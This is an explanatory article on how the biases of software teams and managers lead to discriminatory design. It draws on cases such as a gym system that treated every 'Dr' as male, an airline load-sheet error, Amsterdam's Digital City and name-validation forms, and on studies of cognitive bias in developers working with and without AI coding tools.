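# How the biases of software teams and their managers lead to discriminatory design

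## What a discriminatory design decision is

Discriminatory design means building products that serve some social groups worse than others, usually unintentionally. In software, it can start with who a team imagines as the user, what data it collects, what it tests or which goal its managers measure. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have tried to work out how much of the unfairness comes from the judgement of the people who build software and how much from data, deadlines and commercial pressures.

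In March 2015 Louise Selby, a paediatrician, could not get into the women's changing room at her PureGym in Cambridge, England, although she had an access code. She had joined under the title "Dr", and the chain's computer system registered every "Dr" as a man. According to Elkin's *A gym assumed a woman was a man*, Selby told a local newspaper that the sign-up form had also asked whether she was male or female. The chain's chief executive, Humphrey Cobbold, phoned her to apologise. In Leisure Opportunities' *Pure Gym CEO* he called the fault a "software glitch" and rejected the charge of sexism, noting that the chain had more than 200,000 female members.

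A design decision is any choice by a development team that shapes what the software does and for whom, from the first requirements to launch. In this case, someone wrote a rule that infers a person's sex from their title, copied it from elsewhere, or left it running. A design decision is discriminatory when it leaves a social group worse off without good justification, whether or not anyone intended it. Justification matters because many rules exclude people, some for good reason. The lock on a women's changing room keeps men out, and most people accept the reason, but nobody has offered a reason for keeping out women who are doctors. Intent affects how one judges the person who wrote the rule, but Selby was locked out whatever the intent.

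### Four meanings of "bias"

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement that comes from a mental shortcut. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman traced many of these errors to three shortcuts. Researchers have since identified more than 180 cognitive biases, according to *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024). Two that matter a good deal in software work are anchoring and confirmation bias. Anchoring means staying too close to the first figure or idea one encounters. Confirmation bias means looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, as when a tester tries only the inputs that ought to work. People can make either error without holding any opinion about women, doctors or any other group.

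A stereotype is a fixed belief about what members of a group are like, and a designer may apply one to users without ill will. Prejudice is the hostile or dismissive attitude that often goes with a stereotype.

An implicit association is an automatic link between a group and a trait. Psychologists usually measure it with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed task that Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants sort words or pictures using two keys. If someone sorts faster when "man" and "doctor" share a key than when "woman" and "doctor" do, then by this measure they have an implicit association between men and medicine. They may still sincerely believe that women make equally good doctors. The test measures reaction times, and psychologists dispute how well its scores predict what people do.

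Statistical bias is a systematic error in an estimate, not in a person's thinking. Training data is biased when it misrepresents the people a model will serve, for example because some groups are missing or wrongly labelled. Even careful sampling does not guarantee a fair result. Vakali and Tantalaki cite CrimSAFE, an American tenant-screening program that disproportionately rejected Black and Latino applicants because of their criminal records. Police stop and arrest Black and Latino Americans more readily, so scores based on even a complete record of arrests would reflect that difference.

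Any of these could have locked Selby out. A tester with confirmation bias might have signed up as himself, seen the door open and moved on. A programmer who believed that doctors are men might have written the rule on purpose, and one with only the automatic association might have written it without noticing. Or a supplier might have derived it from old membership records in which nearly every doctor was male. These causes need different remedies, since better records would not fix a careless test. Vakali and Tantalaki argue that one kind of bias can reinforce another, as when judging a case by its resemblance to a typical example makes a stereotype feel true. But the links they draw between mental shortcuts and flaws in AI systems are hypotheses from the literature, and they did not observe developers at work.

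### Different treatment and unequal effect

Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of the group they belong to, as when a recruitment filter marks women down. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everybody when it disadvantages one group more than others. American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact. The classic example of indirect discrimination is redlining, in which American firms denied financial services to residents of neighbourhoods they considered risky. The rule was based only on postal codes, but these correlated closely with ethnicity, so it excluded African Americans.

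The gym's rule is of the indirect kind. The software handled every "Dr" identically, and male doctors had no reason to notice, but the rule still inferred sex from title. It used the title as a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one cares about, even though, according to Selby, the form had already asked for her sex.

Teams often try to avoid direct discrimination by deleting race or sex from their data. Vakali and Tantalaki explain that this does not always work, because a model can infer sex from browsing history and race from a postal code. Deleting the data also prevents the team from checking for discrimination, since it cannot compare error rates for women and men without knowing who is which.

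Even with that knowledge, there is more than one way to measure whether a group is "worse off". *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Because Black and white defendants have different recorded rates of reoffending, a high-risk label that is equally reliable for both groups cannot also have equal error rates for both. Someone has to choose which inequality to remove, and that choice is also a design decision.

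### Who decides what, and when

Product work moves roughly in order through requirements, interface, data and labels, testing and launch, and most teams repeat this sequence in short cycles. Yoo, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Governing AI Systems*, reviewed the research on which roles control which choices.

At the requirements stage, the product manager decides which user problem the team takes up next and in what order it builds features. Product managers usually have influence over engineers and designers but no formal authority. User researchers decide whose experience the team studies, so the evidence leaves out people they never interview. Their findings also often don't inform the decisions they were meant for. Engineers judge what is feasible and what a change would cost. Features they consider expensive frequently drop out of the plan without being formally rejected,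 so a group can lose something it needs without anyone being able to identify when that was decided. Such omissions are harder to fix when they are noticed late, because correcting a requirement costs far more the later a team catches the problem, as Barry Boehm's work on software economics established in 1981.

Designers choose the order of screens, the options on each, and the defaults, which are the options already selected when a screen opens. Defaults are especially influential because most people accept them. Data scientists choose the data and labels, the measure of success, the target a model learns to predict, and often the threshold at which the system acts. Engineers and testers choose which cases to test before release, sometimes with the client who ordered the software. The product manager judges whether the version is ready to launch.

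Executives set goals, budgets and deadlines and can overrule the team. Managerial bias is a systematic skew in how managers, from product managers to executives, choose goals, target users, metrics, deadlines and risks. It can have unequal effects even when it involves no view about a social group. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners who had worked on AI projects across 23 countries and found that fairness often ranked below model performance, delivery dates and missing features. Interviews record what practitioners recall and are willing to report, so they are better evidence that practitioners are familiar with this ranking than of how common it is.

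### Where the unfairness enters

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum offered the best-known division of sources in their 1996 article "Bias in Computer Systems". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places it at the point where algorithmic bias became an academic subject in its own right. They reserved the word "bias" for systems that discriminate systematically and unfairly, so a random fault does not qualify, and they sorted cases by origin:

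- Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes that are there before the system is. It can enter through somebody's deliberate choice or without anyone noticing.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools and from the way designers solve technical problems. In the airline booking systems of the time, a travel agent's screen could show only a few flights at once, so the method of ranking them mattered enormously to the airlines at the bottom.
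- Emergent bias appears only when real people use the finished system, because the users or their society differ from what the designers expected.

An airline incident fits the emergent type best. On 21 July 2020 a Boeing 737 left Birmingham for Mallorca with 38 women listed on its load sheet as children, at 35 kg each instead of 69 kg. The plane therefore weighed 1,244 kg more than the crew's figures showed. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2021) traced the error to newly upgraded check-in software. The programmers worked in a country where "Miss" means a girl and "Ms" a woman. Their rule of counting each "Miss" as a child was correct there but became wrong when the airline used it for British passengers.

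A more recent list follows the development process instead. *Software Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, Freire and Fronchetti, 2024) reviewed 39 papers on software fairness from leading software engineering conferences and journals and extracted eight root causes. The title adapts "technical debt", engineers' term for shortcuts that speed up delivery but make later changes expensive. Much of the harm from fairness debt falls on people outside the company. The table lists each cause, the number of reviewed papers that support it (a paper can count under several) and the closest of Friedman and Nissenbaum's types, which is a matter of interpretation.

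| Root cause | What it refers to | Papers | Nearest 1996 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive bias | Developers' prior judgements and attitudes | 5 | Preexisting |
| Requirements bias | Narrow or non-inclusive gathering of needs | 3 | Preexisting |
| Design bias | Preconceptions or technical preferences in architecture and interface | 14 | Preexisting or technical |
| Historical bias | Past data, legacy systems and earlier decisions | 3 | Preexisting |
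| Training bias | Datasets that misrepresent people | 10 | Preexisting or technical |
| Model bias | Errors and limits of the mathematical model | 9 | Technical |
| Testing bias | No tests that look for unfair behaviour | 3 | None: it lets the others through |
| Societal bias | Discriminatory norms around the software, such as biased hiring | 2 | Preexisting |

The list is more useful to a team than the older division because most entries point to a stage at which someone could act. However, none of its eight entries covers emergent bias, such as when a system becomes unfair because new users arrive. The entries also differ in kind, since training bias is a property of data, testing bias is an omission, and "cognitive bias" covers preconceived attitudes, which psychologists would call stereotype or prejudice. The counts show how often software engineers wrote about each cause between 2017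 and 2023, not how often each cause occurs. Of the 39 papers, 22 were about testing.

One cause can also lead to another. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) gives the example of a bias in the requirements that later becomes a bias in design or testing. This happened with the airline software. Staff discussed passenger titles at training meetings in February 2020 but never discussed the link between title and weight, and nobody then wrote an acceptance test that tried different titles.

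*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) identifies six warning signs of unfairness that practitioners recognise while a project is still running. The study draws on 25 professionals and four AI projects at one Brazilian software company. Four of the signs are technical (oversimplified context, unbalanced datasets, inadequate metrics and improvised testing) and two are human (unawareness of individual diversity and homogeneous teams). Professionals associate these signs with unfairness, but the study does not demonstrate that projects showing them produce less fair software.

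### Would another team have decided otherwise?

Knowing where unfairness entered a design does not show how much the makers' own judgement contributed. That depends on whether a different team, or the same team using a different procedure, would have decided otherwise given the same data, deadline and incentives. If a different team would have, the choice of staff matters, and if the same team would have done better with a checklist or an extra test, its procedure matters. If neither change would have made a difference, the cause lies in the data, the deadline or the incentives, and replacing or retraining the staff will achieve little. A single case seldom settles the question, since nobody reruns the project with other people. Experiments that give different programmers the same task, or similar programmers different data, come closer to settling it.

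A different procedure would very probably have caught the fault at the gym, since one trial membership for a female doctor would have exposed it. It is unknown whether a different team would have written a different rule. Cobbold said that he had explained the cause to Selby, but the article in Leisure Opportunities does not give the explanation, and he declined to name the software's supplier. Motherboard's *When Algorithms Are Sexist* suggested that "perhaps" whoever built the system thought a doctor could not be a woman, but PureGym did not respond to this guess. The rule might equally have been a crude way of filling in old records that lacked a sex, which someone forgot to switch off. The fault proves that the system was unfair to women doctors, but the programmer could have been sexist, careless, or careful but working with a table inherited from someone else.

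A company insider's explanation does not always settle what caused a design fault. In *You don't know what you don't know* (2014), Bock and Welle, both managers at Google, recalled that 5 to 10 percent of videos from YouTube's new iPhone upload app arrived upside down. Left-handed people tend to hold the phone the other way up, and almost all the developers were right-handed. But Search Engine Roundtable's *YouTube Capture* (2013) quotes a YouTube employee describing upside-down videos as a temporary problem in version 1.4 of an app. The two accounts may not concern the same fault. If they do, and earlier versions worked, the team's right-handedness cannot be the whole cause, because the developers were presumably mostly right-handed before version 1.4 too. Their right-handedness could still explain why nobody caught the error before release.

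The airline's error is known to have come from programmers who treated "Miss" as a child's title because that was the convention where they lived, not because they had a low opinion of women. A programmer used to British titles would have known that "Miss" can be an adult, and the same programmers would have found the error with a single test. The women were no worse off than anyone else on board. The AAIB calculated that the aircraft needed 88.2% thrust and had used 88.3%, so the flight remained safe. Although the rule misclassified only women, it was therefore not a discriminatory design decision on that flight. A slightly different use of the same field could have made it one.

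British police forces use facial recognition to search more than 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the system suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the confidence threshold, the score a photograph must reach before the system lists it. The bias fell significantly, but the share of searches that produced a possible match also fell, from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office says that trained officers review the results before anyone acts on them. The chiefs reversed the change even though they knew about the bias. Other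 chiefs under the same pressure for leads might well have done the same, so judging the system by the leads it produced is a likelier cause of the reversal than the individual chiefs.

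## How developers picture their users

Developers rarely know the people who will use their software, but they still have to make decisions about them. The designer of a menu, for example, must choose whether to explain what a menu is. According to *Consequences of Computing*, a guide for computing teachers, interface designers cannot avoid making assumptions about users' skills, interests, taste and learning speed. The interface reflects those assumptions and succeeds to the extent that they are correct.

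Designers who have no information about their users have to guess, which can lead to unfair products. They usually rely on their own habits or a stereotype of the typical user, then choose features to suit this imagined person. After release, the product works well only for people who share the imagined person's traits, and everyone else has to acquire those traits, put up with the trouble or give up. Sometimes the guess then seems correct because people whom the product suits badly stay away, so the next designer looks at the remaining users and concludes that the first designer was right.

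### Software for boys, girls and "students"

The psychologists Charles Huff and Joel Cooper tested how a designer's picture of the user affects a design. According to Frenkel's *Women & Computing* (1990), the question came from Cooper's research in the early 1980s on how video games affect middle-school children. When he told them they were going to play something like Missile Command, an arcade game about shooting down incoming missiles, the boys got excited and the girls said they didn't want to or were no good at it. The girls played as well as the boys, but playing made them nervous, especially in front of him. In another classroom at the same school, teachers had just started using educational software built around a very similar fantasy.

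For *Sex Bias in Educational Software* (1987), Huff and Cooper asked 43 educators with programming experience to each write a conceptual design for a program that would teach seventh-graders to use commas. The researchers gave them a set of choices, such as the theme (a trip, a conversation, a quiz or a game) and the controls (typed commands, a menu or a joystick). They told some designers that the users would be boys, others that they would be girls, and the rest that they would be "students". The designs for girls were learning tools, while those for boys and for "students" were mostly like games.

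The "students" result matters most because the instruction did not mention sex. A designer who hears "for girls" may take it as a request for something different, so the gap between the boys' and girls' programs could come from the wording alone. "Students" contains no such hint, and about half of seventh-graders are girls. Designers who pictured a mixed class should have produced programs between the two kinds. Huff and Cooper, quoted by Frenkel, suggest that both male and female designers may have been "simply using 'male' as the default value ...".

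The data also fit another explanation. The designers may have thought of a game as the normal way to teach 12-year-olds anything, and departed from it only when told the users were girls. They would then have treated girls as the exception without necessarily having boys in mind. The harm depends on how girls respond to the games. Huff and Cooper reported, according to Frenkel, that when other children are present, children who use software designed for the other sex become more anxious and then score lower in the subject. This did not happen when they used the programs in private. The harm therefore came partly from schools putting computers in shared rooms.

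Most of the 43 designers were women, as Huff (1999) points out in *Discovering Embedded Values in Software*, and the bias appeared anyway. This weakens the idea that replacing male designers with women would solve the problem, and suggests that the designers were not simply designing for themselves. They seem to have relied on a common picture of the child at a computer as a boy, which had some basis in the 1980s. In *Genderizing HCI*, a chapter on human-computer interaction, Cassell cites a 1982 finding that 60% of high-school boys but only 5% of girls took computer classes or used a computer outside class. But the software had to teach commas to a whole class, so children who already liked computers were a poor model for its users. Girls' lower use also partly reflected access. Cassell describes a preschool where the boys formed a computer club and kept the girls out. Once the teachers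 set up a schedule, the girls spent as much time at the computer as the boys.

The study had only 43 participants across three conditions, about 14 in each, which is too few to reliably compare male and female designers within a condition. The participants were educators, not professional developers, and they produced only plans. Huff later turned the experiment into a homework exercise for computing students, and he calls the effect robust. The programs for "students" tend to involve violence, competition or hand-eye coordination, while those for girls tend to be plainer and let the child choose things such as the level. But he gives no counts, so the exercise is weaker support than a published replication would be. Designers' default picture of the user may also have shifted since 1987. *Gender-Inclusive HCI Research and Design* (Stumpf, Peters and colleagues, 2020) reports that 45% of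 gamers in 2018 were women, so designers who still picture every gamer as a man are wrong about nearly half of them.

### Scripts and the I-methodology

Huff and Cooper's experiment stopped at the design. To trace how designers' pictures of users shape the finished product, many researchers use an idea from the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich. She observed that innovators constantly imagine their future users and turn these images into technical choices, which give the technology what she called a script. Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn explain in *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam* that a script assigns particular skills, actions and responsibilities to the intended users. Huff has his students work out the assumptions about the owner built into everyday objects such as wristwatches and umbrellas. An umbrella, for instance, is designed for someone with a free hand,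 so it is awkward for a parent carrying a child.

Designers can learn about users explicitly, through surveys or tests, or implicitly. The most common implicit method is the I-methodology, in which designers treat their own preferences and skills as representative of everyone's. They can do this without holding any view about other groups. In *Gendered User-Representations*, Rommes quotes Akrich's conclusion that implicit methods seem to be more powerful than explicit ones, contrary to what designers expect.

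### The Digital City of Amsterdam

The most detailed study of the I-methodology concerns De Digitale Stad ("the Digital City"), one of Europe's first community computer networks. The network opened on 15 January 1994 as a ten-week experiment around Amsterdam's local elections. Its founders wanted to stimulate political discussion and give the public access to the internet. Residents dialled in by modem and used text menus named after places in a city, with a post office for email and a town hall for local politics. According to the project proposal, even "computer illiterates" would be able to take part. More than 3,500 people joined within a week. In an April survey, the residents were mostly young and highly educated, and only 9% were women.

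Marleen Stikker, who had worked in new media, art and politics, conceived and led the project. She had tried similar American networks and had not felt at home among the "boys, mostly science students" she met there. She gathered about thirty volunteers from her own contacts, few of whom had used the internet. The group that invented the city vocabulary had four women and about fifteen men. Stikker and two men, Joost Flint and Félipe Rodriguez, decided which of its ideas to program. Flint, a journalist, wrote the manual, and Rodriguez, a self-taught hacker, did most of the programming. The four men in Rodriguez's hacker group ran the hardware. Women therefore had a good deal of influence, but mostly in creative, supporting and policy roles. No ordinary citizens took part.

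The team made some effort to widen access. They set up a telephone help desk and put terminals in public places, including an old people's home. They translated most of the software into Dutch but ran out of time to change the command keys. They chose the features, however, to suit their own taste. They started with FreePort, an easy menu program from the American networks, but did not want to offer what Stikker called an "amputated" internet. Rodriguez therefore added about six other software packages, and the same key then did different things in different programs. The team expected newcomers to learn by trial and error, because Rodriguez had discovered the internet that way and enjoyed it. When the researchers asked him what the users had wanted, he laughed and said that the founders had built the system because they thought the internet was important.

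Flint, too, relied on his own experience of learning the system when he wrote the manual. He assured readers that the basic actions were easy for anyone who had worked with a computer before. By then the imagined user had narrowed from everybody to people with computer experience, and in the Netherlands more men than women had that experience.

In October 1994 the Digital City introduced a graphical version. Rommes reports that residents could influence its design only if they did the programming themselves. Four did, all of them male hackers, which made a team of six men and one woman. The new version required at least a 386 computer (a type of PC that few households had yet), a colour monitor and a fast modem. Women residents generally had older machines and slower connections. The team kept a text version for people with older machines or slow connections, but the designers themselves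 called it annoying to navigate. Residents who wanted to talk to each other now had to leave the interface and start another program. This affected women more, because they had been in contact with fellow residents more often than men had.

It is unclear how far these choices caused the 9%. The researchers document well what the team chose and why, but they have less evidence about the women who stayed away, since the people they interviewed in 1998 were designers, a moderator and a civil servant. More Dutch men than women owned computers and were active in politics, so even a well-designed network might have attracted mostly men. Some steps in the argument also rely on general research, such as Sherry Turkle's finding that boys are more likely than girls to learn technology by trial and error, rather than on observation of residents. However, women residents rated the first version as more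 user-friendly than men did, perhaps because the women who found it difficult had never joined. The case against the redesign is stronger, because a survey of residents recorded which equipment women had.

*Configuring the User as Everybody*, a 2004 article by Nelly Oudshoorn, Rommes and Marcelle Stienstra that is summarised on AcaWiki, compares the Digital City with New Topia, a commercial platform that people used through a television and a wired phone line. New Topia's sponsor, which manufactured such equipment, also wanted the platform to appeal to everyone. The designers were again mostly men, and they did only limited testing before launch. Wider tests afterwards showed that it appealed mainly to young single men without computers. Most groups opted out of both platforms, although some sociologists emphasise that users adapt technology to their own purposes. The civic project and the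 commercial one ended up with similar users, so neither a public mission nor a profit motive was enough to prevent the problem. Both had mostly male designers and little testing, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered.

### Upside-down videos and a missing calendar

If Bock and Welle are right that YouTube's iPhone videos appeared upside down because the team was right-handed, the videos are an almost pure case of the I-methodology. The team could have made this mistake just by holding the phone as they always did, without any stereotype of left-handed people. Search Engine Roundtable reported a fault that affected videos shot with the record button on the left, and YouTube advised users to rotate them afterwards with an editing tool. If this was the same fault, the users whom the team had forgotten also had to fix the videos. However, Bock and Welle told the story in a post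 about Google's workshop on unconscious bias, and they may have simplified the history of the bug to give it a clear moral.

In 2014 Apple released its Health app and HealthKit, the framework through which other apps store and share health data. Lewis noted in *Apple's Health App Tracks Almost Everything, Except Periods* that users could record their blood alcohol and molybdenum intake, but not their menstrual cycle. She cited a journalist at The Verge who suggested the reason was "perhaps" Apple's mostly male workforce. Apple added reproductive health in 2015, and The Independent's *Apple's Health data app gets period tracking* (2015) repeated this explanation as something "some had said". Neither article quotes anyone from Apple on the cause.

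In *What's New in HealthKit*, a talk for app developers, Tan and Shortlidge (2015) described how Apple's engineers choose which types of data to add. They consider whether hardware exists to measure something, as Bluetooth scales measure weight, whether popular apps already use that kind of data, and feedback from customers and developers. A rule that favours sensors is a plausible rival explanation for why Apple left out periods, since people mostly record them by hand. A team with as many women as men could have followed the same rule and left them out too.

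But the rule does not fully explain the omission. Period-tracking apps such as Clue existed in 2014, and the engineers described cycle and fertility trackers as some of the most popular apps in their category. Reproductive health was also the top request from developers. Tan and Shortlidge's slides even listed Nike Fuel, one company's own score for physical activity, among the existing data types. So reproductive health met the second and third considerations, at least by 2015, and Tan did not say why the first version lacked it. She did say that people who think about measuring health tend to think of devices like activity trackers and smartwatches. That suggests the engineers may have pictured a user with a device on the wrist. This is different from picturing a man, but it has much the same effect on someone who wants to log her period. For the 2015 version, the engineers explicitly described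 the new data types as being for people trying to get pregnant, people trying not to, and people who just wanted a fuller record of their health.

### When the picture is not the cause

A product can suit one group because its maker wants to sell to that group. Until around 1996, girls made up fewer than a quarter of computer-game buyers, and companies saw an untapped market. Mattel's Barbie Fashion Designer, which let players make clothes for the doll, sold 500,000 copies in its first two months. Its designers judged their customers well, and a boy who disliked the game could buy a different one. A one-sided product is easier to defend when people can choose another than when they can't, as with a school program or a city's public network.

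Researching users does not always remove stereotypes about them. Cassell describes Purple Moon, a company that spent thousands of hours researching how girls play and then sold "friendship adventures" about a girl's social life at school. She objects that the new companies designed for "the girl", a single type, while the industry offered boys separate games for sport, fighting, adventure and simulation. Research that reports only what the average girl likes can lead to such designs as easily as guesswork can. Personas, the invented profiles that many teams use to keep users in mind, carry the same risk.

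Stumpf and colleagues estimate that 75 to 80 percent of technology designers and developers are men, and call this one possible reason for unintended gender bias. This is plausible where designers follow the I-methodology, because men who treat themselves as typical users will design for men. Where designers rely on a shared stereotype instead, as the mostly female group in Huff and Cooper's study did, changing the mix of people on the team may reduce bias much less.

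Designers who picture their users accurately may still lack the authority to act on that knowledge. According to *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025), tools that help developers consider social values tend to assume that individual developers have the power to make different decisions. In the Digital City, the policy-makers knew from the survey that few residents were women, but still praised the project's success because many people had joined, and encouraged the designers to innovate. They also refused residents a formal say in the redesign, partly because they lacked the time and staff to make the changes residents wanted.

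## Reasoning errors in engineering work

Developers can also exclude people without having a particular kind of user in mind. They take a mental shortcut that usually works, and when it misleads them, the people harmed happen to be mostly from one group. The same habits that lead a programmer to look for a bug in the wrong file can also lead to a sign-up form that rejects Korean or Czech names.

Suppose a developer builds a form that asks for a customer's name. She requires both a first and a last name, each at least two characters long and containing only the letters A to Z. She tests the form with the names of a dozen colleagues, such as Sarah Cooper and James Miller, and it accepts them all. After launch, the form rejects the Korean surname O, the Czech surname Šedivý, and anyone who has only one name, as many Indonesians do.

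The developer is invented, but real systems have had similar faults. In *Donation form*, a visitor to the website of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates, complained that the donation page required a last name and at least two characters in each box. *Personal names*, a text for software designers, notes that a minimum length would exclude people such as Stephen O and O Rissei. In *Hello, My Name is &lt;Error&gt;*, Gonzalez-Cameron recalled that American college entrance tests required the name exactly as it appeared on identity documents, but the form returned an error at the hyphen or ran out of space. Other systems accept a name and damage it later. According to *Annals of Artificial Stupidity*, companies in Germany tended to drop the first and last letters of the surname of Miroslav Šedivý, a software engineer who runs a Twitter account called "Your Name Is Invalid".

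These complaints don't show how the developers chose their rules. Some may have set a minimum length to stop people from entering initials, and others may have had an old database that could not store accents. So the invented developer shows how common reasoning errors could produce such a form, but nobody knows whether they produced the real forms.

### Five routes to the same form

Anchoring pulls a developer's judgment toward whatever they see first, classically a number. Mohanani, Salman and colleagues illustrate this in *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* with a team split between two offices. On the whiteboard in one office is a question about what the team can finish in the next two weeks, and in the other office the question is about the next two days. If both offices then estimate a feature that takes about a week, the first will tend to give the higher estimate.

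On the name form, the anchor is a set of rules the developer copied from the company's old sign-up page. When a customer called O complains, the developer lowers the minimum length from two characters to one and closes the complaint without asking whether the form needs two names or a list of permitted letters at all. The form now accepts O but still rejects Šedivý and everyone with a single name. Mohanani and colleagues describe studies in which developers behaved much like this, reusing old database queries that did not suit the new situation and changing a system too little when a request conflicted with their first understanding of it.

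Confirmation bias affects what she tests. She believes that the form works, so she enters names that ought to pass. A dozen successes reassure her, but she learns very little from them because her own rules guaranteed that each name would pass. She would learn more from one name that the rules might reject. Software testers tend to run more tests that confirm expected behaviour than tests that could expose a failure, and several studies reviewed by Mohanani and colleagues link this habit to more defects. In one of them, programming expertise seemed to make no difference, so a senior colleague might well have tried the same names.

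Even a tester who wants to break the form can miss the problem. She will probably try an empty box, some digits or a thousand characters, because programmers remember those failures. She is unlikely to think of a one-letter surname unless she has met someone with one. This is availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. She thinks of the names of colleagues, friends and earlier customers, so the form fails people whose names are rare in her surroundings. A developer in Jakarta would probably remember people with a single name but overlook other kinds of names. Unlike stereotyping, this bias does not require the tester to hold any belief about people called O, and she might say such names exist if asked.

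Optimism bias makes estimates too favourable. If the developer promises the sign-up page by Friday and the work overruns, she is likely to drop the tests of unusual names, because she expects few such customers. People give less optimistic estimates when asked how much effort a task requires than when asked how much they can complete in a given number of hours, so a manager who asks what the team can finish by Friday encourages the error. After launch, the developer may take an absence of complaints as proof that the form works, even though a form that rejects people also makes it harder for them to complain. The visitor to Let's Encrypt posted on a public forum after finding no way to contact the website's support staff, but a less patient person might have closed the page.

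The last of the five errors is a preference for defaults, or choosing an option because it is already in place. Many form templates come with a first-name box and a last-name box, and the developer keeps both without deciding that everyone has two names. In *Cognitive Biases in Software Development*, a field study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, one interviewee said of developers, "If there are default options, they'll just use it." This habit can also help users. If the template had a single box that accepted any letter in any script, the same developer would have produced a form that worked for everyone. Whoever writes a popular template in effect decides for all the developers who never change it.

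These five errors overlap. Mohanani and colleagues point out that researchers call it anchoring when people fix on a number, default bias when they fix on a default option, and confirmation bias when they fix on information that supports their beliefs. They suspect that a better understanding of attention would make some of these terms unnecessary. When two of them independently sorted the biases into families, they agreed on only 55% of the biases. The developer who copied the old rules may have anchored on them or accepted them as a default, and nobody could tell which from the finished form. The labels are more useful for finding where she could have checked her reasoning than for identifying a single cause.

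### How often developers make such errors

Mohanani and colleagues reviewed 65 articles, published between 1990 and 2016, that examined 37 cognitive biases in software work. Anchoring appeared in 26 articles, confirmation bias in 23 and overconfidence in 16. These counts reflect how often researchers studied each bias, not how often it affects developers. Most of the empirical studies were laboratory experiments, and the reviewers warn that demonstrating a bias in a laboratory does not show that it significantly affects real projects. The articles examined the effects of only 11 of the 37 biases.

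For the field study, first published in 2020, Chattopadhyay and colleagues watched 10 developers at an American start-up do their normal work for up to an hour each while thinking aloud. They divided the sessions into 2,084 actions, such as reading a file or running a test, and judged whether each involved a cognitive bias. They also noted which actions the developer later undid, redid or discarded, and called these reversals. One developer needed some data from a table but did not know how to write the query. Thinking it would be easiest, he spent 18 minutes collecting the data by hand, found it much harder than he had expected, and went back to learn the query. The researchers coded this as a preconception and a preference for convenience.

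They judged 953 of the 2,084 actions (45.7%) to be biased. The developers reversed 759 of the biased actions (80%), compared with 345 of the 1,131 others (31%). The article's abstract gives the share of biased actions as "about 70%", but the results give a similar figure for the share of reversed actions that involved a bias. The article also gives inconsistent figures for the time that developers lost, so the counts are the safer evidence.

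The gap between 80% and 31% is wide, but the method may have exaggerated it. The same researchers coded both the biases and the reversals, which left room for hindsight bias, one of the errors that this research describes. An observer who knows that a developer wasted 18 minutes can easily see the decision that led there as biased, although the same decision might have looked like a sensible way to save time if it had worked. The sample was also small, with 10 developers from one company who had a median of two years' experience. The statistical test treated their 2,084 actions as independent, which they were not.

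### From writing code to judging it

AI coding tools change the decisions that a developer has to make. If she writes a name form herself, she chooses each validation rule, but if a model writes it, she has to decide whether its rules are good enough. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move from generating solutions to evaluating them. It cites a report by the code-hosting platform GitHub that more than 92% of developers now use AI coding tools, though that figure does not show how much code AI writes. In the study's own sessions, 808 of the 2,013 recorded actions (40%) involved a language model.

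The researchers observed seven students and seven professional developers, each working for an hour on a project of their own. Two of the researchers had also worked on the earlier field study, so this one is not an independent check of it. With help from a cognitive psychologist, they drew up 15 categories of bias suited to work with AI, and by these categories 983 of 2,013 actions (48.8%) were biased. The abstract gives 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved language models, but in the results it is the share of model-related actions that were biased (456 of 808). Of the other 1,205 actions, 44% were biased. Participants were therefore more prone to bias when using a model, but more than half of their biased actions did not involve one.

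The most common bias in work with AI models was "instant gratification", a preference for whatever works right away, which the researchers found in 156 actions. The second most common was "suggester preference", or accepting a suggestion because a machine made it, which they found in 102. One professional who was building a dashboard did not want to deal with HTML, the language of web pages, so he pasted in ChatGPT's code without reviewing it. When it failed, he did the same with another tool until a version ran without errors seven minutes later. A name form that rejects some users' names would pass this test, because it would accept the developer's own name. Bias also made some developers too sceptical. One dismissed a correct answer from ChatGPT because an earlier answer had been wrong.

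The researchers also coded the sessions with the ten categories from the earlier study, which allows a direct comparison:

| | Without AI tools (10 developers) | With AI tools (14 developers) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions observed | 2,084 | 2,013 |
| Actions coded as biased | 953 (45.7%) | 949 (47.1%) |
| Biased actions later reversed | 759 (79.6%) | 257 (27.1%) |
| Other actions later reversed | 345 (30.5%) | 248 (23.3%) |

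The share of biased actions is almost the same, but the link between bias and reversal nearly disappears, and the remaining difference is not statistically significant. The first study may have overstated the link, or developers who accept generated code may overlook errors they would have run into while writing it themselves. The counts cannot show whether either explanation is correct, because the two groups differed in more than their tools.

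Zhou and colleagues never observed a preference for defaults, even though 22 other developers they surveyed thought it common. Watching people work may be a poor way to detect it, because a developer who leaves a template's two name boxes unchanged does nothing that an observer could record.

### What reversals miss

A reversal occurs only if the developer notices something wrong, so both field studies measured the errors that took up developers' time and effort. The name form would have looked like a success in either study, because the developer would have written the rules, watched a dozen names pass and moved on without a reversal. The form would have rejected a user some months later, in another city. Counting reversals therefore tends to miss errors that harm users but don't affect the developer.

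The research has also paid little attention to social groups. Mohanani and colleagues reviewed 65 articles covering 37 biases. Stereotypes and cultural bias were not among them, and only two of the articles dealt with any social bias, in both cases the tendency to follow the majority. Chattopadhyay and colleagues could not examine whether bias varied with the developer's gender because very few of their participants were women.

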